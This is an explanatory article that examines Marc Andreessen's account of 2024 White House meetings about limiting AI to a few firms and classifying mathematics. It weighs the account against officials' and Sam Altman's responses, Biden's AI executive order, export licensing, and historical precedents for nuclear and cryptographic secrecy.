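# Marc Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration planned to confine AI to two or three firms

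## What did Andreessen say he was told?

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. In 2024 he said that Biden administration officials had told him in private meetings that they intended to have two or three large companies develop artificial intelligence under government control, with no part for startups, and that the government could make areas of mathematics secret if it needed to. He cited the meetings as one reason he endorsed Donald Trump in that year's presidential election. No recording or minutes of the meetings have surfaced. The public accounts come from two participants, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who have told the story several times, sometimes with differences.

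Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and then co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.2 billion. In 2009 he and Horowitz launched the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. The firm managed more than $40 billion in January 2025, according to the Hoover Institution, and $90 billion a year later, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026).

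Rules on AI directly affect that money. The firm invests in AI startups, including Cognition and TypeSafe AI, whose announcements appear alongside a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). It also speaks for startups in general, which it calls Little Tech to distinguish them from the largest technology companies. Few startups can afford to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Many instead build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter them. The firm campaigns for open-weight models, and in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) it blamed the Biden administration's preference for closed models for letting Chinese developers take the lead in open ones. Andreessen has also sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies, which was publishing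 open-weight models in 2024.

In 2024, the founders publicly complained about Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to give the government information about any model they trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Reporting differs from licensing, under which a company needs the government's permission to build or release a model. Much of what Andreessen says he heard would have required something closer to licensing.

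### The meetings

Andreessen described the time and place in most detail to the columnist Ross Douthat, in The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump’s Arms* (2025). Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* includes a long extract. Andreessen said that he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, could not get a meeting with Biden, and instead met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core".

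On their own podcast in July 2024, Horowitz had already named some of the officials the two men met. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile commentary by Mike Masnick, quotes the episode at length, including this passage. Horowitz mentioned White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, then added "and so forth", which leaves room for others. The list is good evidence that the founders had access to the top of the administration, but it doesn't show who said what, because Horowitz did not date these conversations or connect any of the three officials with a remark about startups or mathematics.

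Andreessen has not said who made the remarks either. When the podcast host Joe Rogan asked him which agencies were behind the administration's campaign against his industry, he listed the regulators of securities, competition, commodities, consumer finance and aviation, mostly in connection with cryptocurrency and drones. Only the consumer finance bureau came up in connection with AI, and none of the five is part of the White House. Only Horowitz has given a detail that narrows the possibilities. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), recorded that February, he attributed the answer about mathematics to a single official and called that person "he". If the pronoun is accurate, it rules out only Raimondo.

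### Four tellings

The story first came out in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the endorsement episode of the Ben & Marc Show, which compared the two candidates' technology policies. It was posted on 16 July, about two months after the meetings. Andreessen appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience* on 26 November, three weeks after Trump's victory, and spoke to Bari Weiss of The Free Press in December. He and his wife had made a small early investment in The Free Press, a news and opinion company, as its *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* disclosed. The conversation with Douthat followed on 17 January 2025.

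The quotes below from Andreessen's Rogan interview come from Speak AI's *#2234*, an unedited machine transcript that repeats some words and puts some lines under the wrong speaker. Andreessen did not attribute the remarks to a named official in any of the four accounts.

| Telling | A few companies | Startups | Mathematics | Status of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Marc Show, July 2024 | The executive order would create "an OPEC of AI"; motive left open | No reported remark by an official | "we will classify any area of math" that leads in a bad direction | Answer on mathematics "verbatim"; the rest is his own argument |
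| Rogan, November 2024 | "2 or 3 companies", which the government would control | "don't even start startups" | Not in his account of the meetings | Loose paraphrase: "this sort of thing" |
| Weiss, December 2024 | Two or three large companies working closely with the government | Do not fund them; the government would not allow them | The same treatment for "the math underneath AI" | Reported speech |
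| Douthat, January 2025 | "a function of two or three large companies" | "There will be no start-ups" | "If we need to do that for math or A.I." | Reported speech |

### Two or three companies

In July Andreessen complained that a published policy, the executive order, would create an AI equivalent of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that limits production to hold up prices. Fortune reported that he then asked, "Is this ignorance or is this malevolence?" He was asking whether officials did not understand what they were doing or were building a cartel on purpose.

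By November he had dropped the question. He told Rogan that the administration wanted a small number of AI companies so that it could "put them in a headlock". He described this as regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the established companies they ought to restrain. His example was the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. By his account, the big banks grew bigger and the number of new banks fell to zero, because newcomers could not afford the lawyers and compliance staff that the rules required. He said the heads of some large AI companies wanted the same bargain, in which they would do what the government asked in return for protection from startups.

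Andreessen could have offered all of that analysis without meeting any officials. He brought up the meetings about ten minutes later. He said officials had been "taking us through their plans", which were for a few large companies that the government would completely regulate and control. He said they had told him the matter was already finished. He moved between his theory of the administration's motives and his account of what officials said, so even friendly listeners had trouble telling the two apart. Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024) agrees that the Democrats were trying to dominate AI, but says that watching the whole episode did not make clear whether someone from the administration had laid out such a plan to Andreessen, or who.

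The hardest part of Andreessen's account to explain is how it changed between July and November. If officials told him at the May meetings that AI would come down to two or three companies under their control, he already had his answer when he asked in July whether they intended a cartel. A wish to keep the conversation private does not explain the difference, since in the same July episode he quoted the official answer on mathematics and called it verbatim. He may have asked the question for effect, in which case the two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. But he would then have been holding back his best evidence in a 90-minute broadcast meant to justify an endorsement. Neither Fortune's report of the episode nor the long passages in Techdirt mention an official announcing a plan for a cartel.

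In July, Horowitz described how the White House thought about AI. People there, he said, "know" that startups will not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". He was being sarcastic about their certainty, and he added that they had apparently never heard of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets developers with less money catch up. An official can believe that training costs will leave only a few firms at the frontier without wanting that result, let alone planning to enforce it. Horowitz argued that the officials were wrong about the technology, whereas Andreessen later complained that they meant to make the prediction come true by force.

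The two founders may have been describing different remarks, or the same remark heard differently. If Andreessen's later versions are accurate, the remarks were too blunt to be read as a forecast. In the Douthat interview, he says the officials added that they would directly regulate and control the companies. His description of the meeting had also changed slightly by then. He told Rogan that officials presented their plans, but he told Douthat that he and Horowitz relayed their concerns and that this was the response. This is a change of emphasis, since both could have happened in one meeting, though an official answering a complaint may speak more sharply than one explaining a policy.

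### No startups

The difference between a forecast and a ban matters even more for the second assertion, and the Rogan interview contains both. Andreessen said officials told him not to bother with startups because "There's no way that they can succeed". His next sentence was "There's no way that we're gonna permit that to happen". The first is commercial advice that an investor might hear from anybody who thinks scale decides everything, while the second is a threat to use state power. If officials said only the first, Andreessen's story loses most of its force.

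Andreessen's claim also varies in scope. He described it to Weiss partly as a warning to him, as an investor, not to fund AI startups. He told Douthat the message was that people could no longer found a company, write code and release it on the internet. That version would include open-weight models and a lot of ordinary software. None of the versions makes clear what counts as an AI startup. The term ordinarily covers both companies that train their own frontier models and companies that sell legal or medical products built on someone else's model, and a venture capital firm will own many more of the second kind. Horowitz's July remark was limited to big models, but Andreessen's later remarks were not.

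Reports of the July episode don't mention an official barring startups, so this part of the story seems to have become public about six months after the meetings. The apparent omission isn't a denial, but it is odd, because Andreessen did talk in that episode about the end of startups and venture capital, and he blamed a tax.

### Mathematics as a state secret

The third assertion is the best sourced. Andreessen told it within about two months of the event and repeated it to Weiss and Douthat, and Horowitz gave his own supporting version in 2026. All the accounts share the same outline, in which the founders objected that AI is only mathematics and an official replied that the government had classified physics before.

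The comparison has a basis in US law, which treats information about nuclear weapons as restricted data. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a physicist outside the government worked it out. Andreessen took the official to mean that the same could happen to the mathematics of AI. In July he gave the example of linear algebra, the study of vectors and matrices, which neural networks use constantly and universities teach to first-year students.

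The accounts agree much more on the outline of the exchange than on its wording. In the July account, the founders argued that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, would end in bans on kinds of higher mathematics. Andreessen said the reply was that research in whole areas of physics had "vanished" in the nuclear era and that the government was "absolutely capable" of doing the same for AI. He told Douthat that the founders had asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, and that the reply was that the government would do it if it needed to. Horowitz recalled making the mathematics argument himself, saying that restricting models means either outlawing parts of mathematics or saying that "you can't do enough math". By his account, the official answered, "Yes, we can do that", and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s.

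These versions cannot all be word for word, so Andreessen's "verbatim" in July is best read as an assurance that he was not exaggerating. In Horowitz's account, the official says the government can classify fields of mathematics. In Andreessen's July account, the official says the government will classify any field that looks dangerous, and in his January account, that it will do so if necessary. No version has an official naming a field to be classified or describing work already under way. In 2026 an interviewer offered Horowitz the stronger reading, that he had been dismayed to hear of "plans to classify AI progress". Horowitz replied by recounting the exchange, and in his account the official mentioned no plan.

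### The reasons for endorsing Trump

In the July episode the founders gave three policy reasons for their choice: taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen put the tax first. Biden's Treasury had proposed an annual 25% tax on unrealised capital gains, the rise in value of assets that the owner has not sold, for people worth more than $100 million. A founder whose company had a high valuation would owe cash on shares that were hard to sell, and would have to sell off pieces of the company to pay. Andreessen called the proposal "sort of the final straw for me" and said that startups would become "completely implausible" and firms like his would cease to exist.

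The Rogan interview suggests a different cause. After Andreessen described the meetings, one of the two men asked what a person does after a meeting like that, and the answer was to endorse Donald Trump. Speak AI's software attributed both lines to Rogan. A caption on the clip, which Power Line reproduced, attributed the question to Rogan and the answer to Andreessen, which fits the conversation better.

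The two explanations are compatible. A final straw implies earlier grievances, AI was already on the list in July, and a quick reply to a podcast host is not a full statement of motive. Andreessen's explanation to Douthat falls between the two. He said the administration's treatment of cryptocurrency had baffled the founders, and they decided to enter politics when it threatened to treat AI the same way. In the Hoover interview of January 2025, he dated his estrangement from the Democrats much earlier, to disputes over employee activism and online speech at social media companies from 2013 onwards.

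The founders also complained in July that Biden would not see them and that Gary Gensler, who was pursuing the cryptocurrency industry as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet. Trump had hosted them for a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club ten days earlier, and they said they had confirmed with him his platform's promise to repeal the executive order. Masnick concludes that the policy arguments were a cover for wanting a president who returned their calls. The July episode only partly supports that, since much of it concerned a tax that would have cost Andreessen and his founders a great deal of money regardless of their access to the president. According to The Free Press, Andreessen later gave at least $4.5 million to political committees supporting Trump.

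## Do others who dealt with the administration confirm it?

Only Horowitz has backed Andreessen's account from first-hand knowledge, and he shares Andreessen's firm and investments and supported the same candidate. Three other people who dealt closely with the administration's AI work have since responded to the claim or to questions about it: Jake Sullivan, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI. Of the three, only Altman called the claim untrue, and he was talking about different meetings from Andreessen's.

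### The officials

Sullivan gave his version in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 18 January 2025, days before he left office. The column summarised what Andreessen had told Weiss, then reported that Sullivan remembered a conversation with Andreessen that had a very different tone. Sullivan recalled Andreessen arguing that a national security adviser should think about more than the dangers of AI, and should also want the world's AI applications to run on "American rails" rather than another country's. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point".

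Sullivan was well placed to know about any plan. Horowitz had named him among the officials the founders met, and the White House could hardly have put AI under government control without its national security adviser. But he described what Andreessen said to him without giving his own reply. Axios does not quote him denying that colleagues wanted to confine AI to a few companies, or saying whether the conversation took place during the May 2024 visit. He also had a record to defend and hoped to work on AI in the private sector.

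In July 2023, ten months before the meetings, Andreessen told Rogan that his Washington conversations about AI with the "exact same person" could "go very differently" depending on whether China came up, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen AI policy conversations in DC go differently once China brought up* (2023). In the conversations without China, he said, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them. The conversation Sullivan remembers is plainly the one about China. Andreessen could have had that one with Sullivan and the hostile one with somebody else, or conceivably both with Sullivan.

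Other parts of the Axios interview come closer to Andreessen's account. Sullivan said that private companies now held such powerful capabilities that they and the government would need "a new model of relationship". This might mean regulation and some government support, he said, or "something more ambitious than that". He added that some of the smartest people he knew were still working out the answer. So at least one very senior official was considering tighter control of the industry, but he was treating the question as open, eight months after the meetings at which Andreessen says officials told him it was settled.

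Sullivan sounded even more cautious in mid-2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he counted the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands among AI's serious risks. He said it was hard to be "too dictating" about rules when nobody knew where the technology was going, and he preferred to prepare tools that Congress or the executive branch could use if needed. By then he was a Harvard professor looking back on a policy his successors had attacked, so he had good reason to sound moderate.

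Buchanan's March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times is even less relevant to the meetings. Klein mentioned that Andreessen had criticised the administration, then asked whether the policy debate was about anything, given that the government had asked for little beyond safety data. Buchanan answered that officials ought to understand a technology before they act on it. He defended the controls on chip exports and said the administration had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing models, so that the next team could decide how much to regulate. Klein did not ask what anyone had told Andreessen, and Buchanan did not address it.

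Buchanan helped make that policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has since hired him and two other members of Biden's AI staff, Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it might well have been one of the companies chosen if the administration had picked two or three.

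Jeff Zients and Gina Raimondo, the other two officials Horowitz named, could say more than Buchanan about what the founders heard. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, might too. The coverage in Axios, Fox Business, TechCrunch and Techdirt includes no response from any of them to Andreessen's account. The lack of a response is weak evidence for either side, since Andreessen has never accused an official by name and few officials volunteer a response to an accusation that doesn't name them.

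### The companies that stood to gain

OpenAI would have been an obvious choice for a plan to leave AI to two or three companies, so Altman had a better chance than most people of hearing about one. Weiss asked him about the claim soon after she interviewed Andreessen, before Trump's inauguration. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

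Weiss then asked whether OpenAI and other AI companies had been meeting with the administration to discuss such an arrangement. Altman agreed that they had been in a room together, but said officials had never proposed that only a few companies could build AI and would have to do as they were told. He also began to say that he doubted the administration was competent enough for such a scheme, but didn't finish the sentence.

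One of those meetings, on 4 May 2023, is on record. Altman attended with the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and the White House list of those present includes Zients, Sullivan and Prabhakar. Altman told Weiss he had also talked with Raimondo, whom he praised. So he had dealt with all three officials Horowitz named. But he could not know what they said to other visitors, and this meeting took place a year before Andreessen's. The guest list also helps explain Andreessen's suspicion, because a startup investor who saw four large or well-funded developers meeting the president's chief of staff could easily conclude that the government had chosen its partners.

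Altman had an obvious motive to deny the story, because confirming it would have meant admitting that OpenAI had discussed joining a cartel. But he also had a motive to go along with it. He was courting the incoming administration, which would have welcomed a story about Democratic officials suppressing startups, and he had confirmed that he would give $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. His denial carries a little more weight than a loyal Democrat's would, because he rejected the story even though he was willing to disparage Biden's team as "not that effective".

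In the same interview, Altman described a policy that a hostile listener could mistake for the one Andreessen fears. He said safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others", and that rules that put smaller efforts at a disadvantage would be a real mistake. Altman wanted the government to regulate a few companies and leave everyone else alone, including startups, whereas Andreessen says officials intended to forbid everyone else.

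### What the press could check

TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration about AI*, published on 14 December 2024, came closest to a fact-check among the early reports. It noted that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how those people would recall the discussions. It also listed some of his interests. His firm had backed the AI companies xAI, Mistral AI and Character.AI, and he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in June 2023, long before the meetings. Since the election he had spent about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, where he helped interview candidates for government posts.

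TechCrunch compared the claim with the administration's published measures and found those less drastic. It went too far in describing the 2023 executive order as a set of voluntary commitments, since the order made some reporting compulsory. The comparison also cannot establish what somebody said in a private meeting. In Techdirt, Masnick says the founders' claims that Biden was holding back large models are false, but he also offers no evidence about the conversations.

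Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI risk, calls the story "at best" a "huge willful misunderstanding" of something that someone in the administration said, but he cites no witness. He was arguing against the hosts of the All-In podcast, including David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had been repeating the claim about two or three companies as fact. Mowshowitz believes the story began with Andreessen. If so, the hosts are not a second source for it.

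Sacks later endorsed the account outright. At the start of March 2026, he answered "True" to a video of Andreessen telling the story, in a post with nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). There is no evidence that Sacks attended the meetings. Like Andreessen, he invests in technology companies, and he used the post to attack Anthropic for hiring Biden's AI staff.

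### Four readings of the meetings

Officials may have described a plan that the White House had already settled. The best support for this is the version Andreessen gave Douthat, extracted in Mind Matters, in which the officials said they would carry out their approach during the rest of Biden's term and a second one. In this version, the founders objected that the approach seemed "really radical" and the officials defended it, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. Sullivan's talk of a more ambitious relationship with the companies also suggests that such ideas were circulating.

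But Altman's testimony counts against a settled plan, because officials could hardly have carried one out without telling the companies they meant to control. In January 2024 the administration also invited outside groups to a public session on competition in AI. Staff from the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and both federal competition agencies attended, according to the White House (2024). Officials could still have been planning a cartel in private, but they would have had to keep it secret even after the change of government. By the time of his post, Sacks had worked for more than a year in the new administration, which had the agencies' files and a strong reason to publish any incriminating memo. The post, as MRC Free Speech America quotes it, endorsed Andreessen's claim without providing a document.

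A single official speaking loosely would explain more of the testimony. Horowitz attributes the answer about mathematics to one man. If that man also made the remarks about startups, Sullivan could truthfully remember a friendly talk and Altman could say the same of having heard nothing of the kind. An official who was tired of lobbying, or who enjoyed sounding tough, might have presented his own opinion as policy. Andreessen told Weiss that the administration's young staff were "radicalized" and "out for blood", which makes an outburst easy to imagine. But Andreessen also told Douthat he had met very senior people, and he consistently says "they". The official would also have had to speak loosely about several subjects in a row, without correction from any colleagues present.

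Daniel Eth, a researcher on AI policy, suggested in June 2026 that the officials were making a forecast. On this reading, an official said that training costs were rising so fast that only two or three companies could stay at the frontier, that the government would regulate those companies closely because their models would have military uses, and that a startup that tried to compete would waste its investors' money. Andreessen, who funds startups, would then have mistaken this prediction about the market for a decision by the state.

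Much of the evidence fits this reading. Horowitz's own description of the White House view in July 2024 was a forecast of this sort, and Altman's remarks show that people who favoured regulating only a handful of companies could also want to protect small ones. It also matters that Andreessen already believed in 2023 that the government wanted to hurt technology companies. Even one of his harsher lines is ambiguous. He told Rogan that officials had said "this" was "already over". The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring and endorsed Trump* added in brackets that "this" meant the control of AI, but it could equally have meant the race to build the largest models, which the officials thought the big companies had won.

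The forecast reading is wrong, though, if Andreessen's other quotations are even roughly accurate, because they include threats to forbid startups. Its defenders have to suppose that he added the threats himself, perhaps without noticing, as he retold the story. That is close to the last possibility, that he exaggerated.

The case that Andreessen exaggerated rests mostly on timing and interest. The claims about startups became public after Trump had won, when Andreessen was helping to staff the new government and had an endorsement to justify. They also suited his firm's investments, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed them.

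It is much harder to believe that the founders made the story up entirely. Sullivan confirms that he and Andreessen talked about AI. The founders also told the mathematics story in the same July episode in which Horowitz named Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo, any of whom could have contradicted them during an election campaign. When Sullivan did respond, he praised Andreessen's argument and did not accuse him of making anything up.

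## Did the administration's policies match the claim?

Nothing the Biden administration published would have confined AI to two or three companies or stopped anyone from founding a startup. But the administration often turned to large developers first, and in its last week it imposed licensing on exports of the most powerful closed models. No law in 2024 let officials classify a private researcher's theorem about neural networks, though American officials had tried before to keep privately produced science secret and had sometimes succeeded.

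### What the 2023 order required

The main demand on developers in Biden's 2023 executive order was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building or intending to build "dual-use foundation models". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights and how they protected both. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

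The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations until Commerce settled on its own technical definition. Developers above that threshold only had to report. Nothing in the order let officials refuse a training run, block a release or decide who could enter the market. The reporting requirement could still help officials pressure companies informally, because it gave them the companies' test results.

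A rough calculation gives the cost of reaching the threshold. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time of the May 2024 meetings, could in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. Developers typically got around 40% of that in training, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

If renting one chip costs $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. A company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to finish it. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold, for the largest model it published in July 2024, which was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time.

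A startup building on someone else's model would never have come near the reporting threshold, but a few very well-funded startups might have. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, announced a $6 billion funding round in late May 2024, the same month as the meetings, with a16z among the investors. If xAI had crossed the threshold, it would have had to report to the government but could have continued training.

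For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, Biden set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, which would cost about $140,000 by the same arithmetic. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about ten times that much computation to train a protein model it announced in June 2024. At the same time, it announced $142 million in funding and published the weights of a smaller version. This is hard to reconcile with a ban on AI startups, although the company could reasonably have objected to the reporting paperwork.

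Biden told Commerce to update the definition regularly, so the department could have lowered the threshold. Even with the threshold unchanged, cheaper chips would have brought more companies under the requirement each year. In September 2024 Commerce proposed quarterly reports and kept the general threshold at 10^26, estimating that no more than 15 companies would have to file. It never completed the rule. The proposal came after Andreessen's meetings, so it cannot show what officials were considering in May, but it gives no sign of a plan to cover smaller companies.

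Andreessen did not find the order very threatening at first. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), recorded on 30 January, he called its direct commands "quite benign" and said the best thing about it was that it had not openly tried to kill AI. He worried more that it had encouraged about 15 agencies to take up AI in undefined ways. By July he was saying that the order would create an OPEC of AI.

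The text had not changed in those six months. His new alarm would make sense if officials told him in May that they planned to go much further, so it counts in favour of his account, but the approaching election could also explain it. Four months before the meetings, he had told his interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, that people working on the order had discussed ideas that were "much worse" and more hostile to the technology, so he already believed that some people involved wanted harsher rules.

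### Competition and open models

A plan to confine AI to two or three firms would have contradicted much of what Biden told his agencies to do. His executive order on AI committed the government to "a fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" and told it to address the risk that dominant firms would use their chips, cloud storage and data against competitors. The order required agencies writing AI rules to promote competition where they thought it appropriate, and it encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, to consider using its power to make rules.

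These were soft instructions, and little money came with them. The Small Business Administration was to set aside up to $2 million in prizes for programmes that train startups, which would have paid for about 1% of one training run at the threshold. Biden also ordered a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would lend out computing power, data and models. A White House summary said this would help researchers and smaller companies, but the order mentions only "the research community". The pilot shared its computers among many projects, so it would not have enabled anyone to build a rival to OpenAI.

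Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, convened the January 2024 meeting on competition. The same summary lists the guests, most of whom were law professors or anti-monopoly campaigners. Matt Stoller and Barry Lynn, two prominent critics of the large technology companies, attended. The participants discussed concentration in chips, computing power, talent and data, and the need to scrutinise partnerships across the industry. The White House was listening to people who wanted to curb the largest companies. However, Yelp, the review site, was the only company among the outside guests, and no AI startup or venture capitalist took part.

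Later that month the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their AI investments and partnerships. The members of any government-approved cartel would probably have come from those five companies. The White House did not direct the commission day to day, so the inquiry is better evidence about the government as a whole than about the officials Andreessen met.

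Open-weight models are the best test of the broader version of the claim, in which people could no longer write AI code and release it on the internet. A government that wants to control a few companies has to worry about open weights, because it cannot recall a model that anyone can download. At Biden's request, the Commerce Department published a report on them on 30 July 2024, about two months after the meetings. Its staff found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that point. They left open the possibility of later restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and build the expertise to act if the risks grew.

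Gina Raimondo, one of the three officials Horowitz named, ran that department. If the White House had decided by May to end open AI models, she either did not know or let her staff publish the opposite advice. The founders had publicly attacked the administration two weeks before the report came out. Their pressure may have affected its tone, but the department had been taking comments since February, so it is unlikely to have reversed its conclusions in two weeks.

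### How close the large companies were

Andreessen had better grounds for suspecting favouritism. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments it had negotiated with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks and guard unreleased model weights. Eight more companies signed in September, including the smaller developers Cohere and Stability AI. The first seven had the chance to shape promises that later companies could only accept or refuse, which is one way regulatory capture begins. But the commitments gave the signatories no exclusive rights, and Anthropic and Inflection were young startups.

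The AI Safety and Security Board looked even more like an inner circle, but it had no power to approve models or keep competitors out. Biden created it in the 2023 order to advise the Department of Homeland Security on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The department named the 22 members in April 2024, weeks before Andreessen's visit. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. No member was a venture capitalist or came from Meta, whose board Andreessen sat on.

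The order also contains evidence that officials were considering more than reporting requirements. Biden asked Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Licensing had respectable supporters, including Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. An official who expected licensing to be adopted could have described a future in which the government tightly controlled a few developers. But the request covered only models that might pose these weapons risks, and someone would still have had to adopt any recommendation.

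The Commerce Department adopted a form of licensing in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, but only for exports. The rule required companies to get permission to send advanced chips to most of the world, or to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It made exceptions for small chip orders and close allies, and exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Large cloud companies could apply for a general approval to build data centres abroad, but a startup would have struggled to get one. An American company could still train any model at home and sell or publish it there without permission. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before most of its requirements took effect.

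The rule's history matters more to Andreessen's story than how briefly it lasted. In October 2024 Sullivan previewed it in a speech at the National Defense University and said it came out of about a year of talks with allies and industry, some in the White House Situation Room. Officials were therefore probably discussing it when Andreessen and Horowitz visited. Someone describing this work could have talked about government control over the most powerful closed models and close cooperation with "leading American AI firms", a phrase Sullivan used in the speech. A startup investor might well have taken that to mean a plan for a cartel.

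In the speech, Sullivan also praised the fact that private companies led AI development and called for "fair competition and open markets". He was speaking in public less than two weeks before the election, when no official would have announced an unpopular plan.

The same caution applies to the whole published record, because Andreessen says officials were describing what they would do during a second term, which never happened. Governments hold back plans they expect voters or companies to dislike. Executive orders are also easy to replace. Trump's January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) treats the 2023 order as already revoked and directs advisers to review everything agencies had done under it. A re-elected Biden could have issued a stricter order just as quickly. So the mild official texts do not rule out that someone in the White House wanted something harsher.

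A general licensing system for AI developers would probably have needed an act of Congress, or a reading of the Defense Production Act so aggressive that companies would have challenged it in court. That makes it harder to believe that officials had already decided to confine AI to two or three firms. An official in May 2024 could have wanted or expected such a licensing system, but could not have promised it.

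### Could the government have classified mathematics?

Congress created the category of restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in a second act in 1954. The category covers information about designing and making nuclear weapons, producing the material that fuels them, and using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Officials have long read it to cover private work as well, an idea often called "born secret".

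Ordinary classification is much narrower. Under an executive order President Obama issued in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, pays someone to produce or otherwise controls. They cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security. The order doesn't cover a theorem about neural networks that a mathematician proves without government money, or a better training method that a company invents on its own.

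The official in Andreessen's story was also wrong about physics if he said whole areas of it had vanished. German chemists published the discovery of fission in January 1939, and physicists around the world repeated the experiments within weeks. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on the subject, two years before the army took charge of the bomb project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

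After the war the government kept secret its weapon designs, its methods of enriching uranium and, until the mid-1950s, much of the engineering of reactors. But it had explained the bomb's basic physics to the public in August 1945, and quantum mechanics and most nuclear physics stayed in textbooks throughout. An equivalent policy for AI would have covered the methods of training frontier models but not the underlying mathematics, such as linear algebra. The leading companies already kept those training methods secret for commercial reasons.

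The government tested its power over private knowledge in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained restricted data, even though Morland had never had access to secrets. A federal judge blocked publication, a very rare step in American law. Six months later, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the First Amendment allows the state to suppress an idea that a citizen worked out independently.

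Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a closer precedent because it consists largely of mathematics. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, warned academic cryptographers that presenting their results at conferences might break the law on arms exports. Stanford's Martin Hellman, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, went ahead with his group's talks. In 1978 the government used a law that lets it keep patent applications secret to put secrecy orders on two private inventions for scrambling messages. It withdrew both orders after a public outcry.

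That same year, Justice Department lawyers advised that applying the arms export rules to private mathematicians' ideas was unconstitutional. The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a committee of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and some did.

The fight resumed in the 1990s, this time over software. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because his free encryption program had spread abroad, then closed the case without charges. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A panel of appeal judges ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code can be protected speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 before the court reached a final decision.

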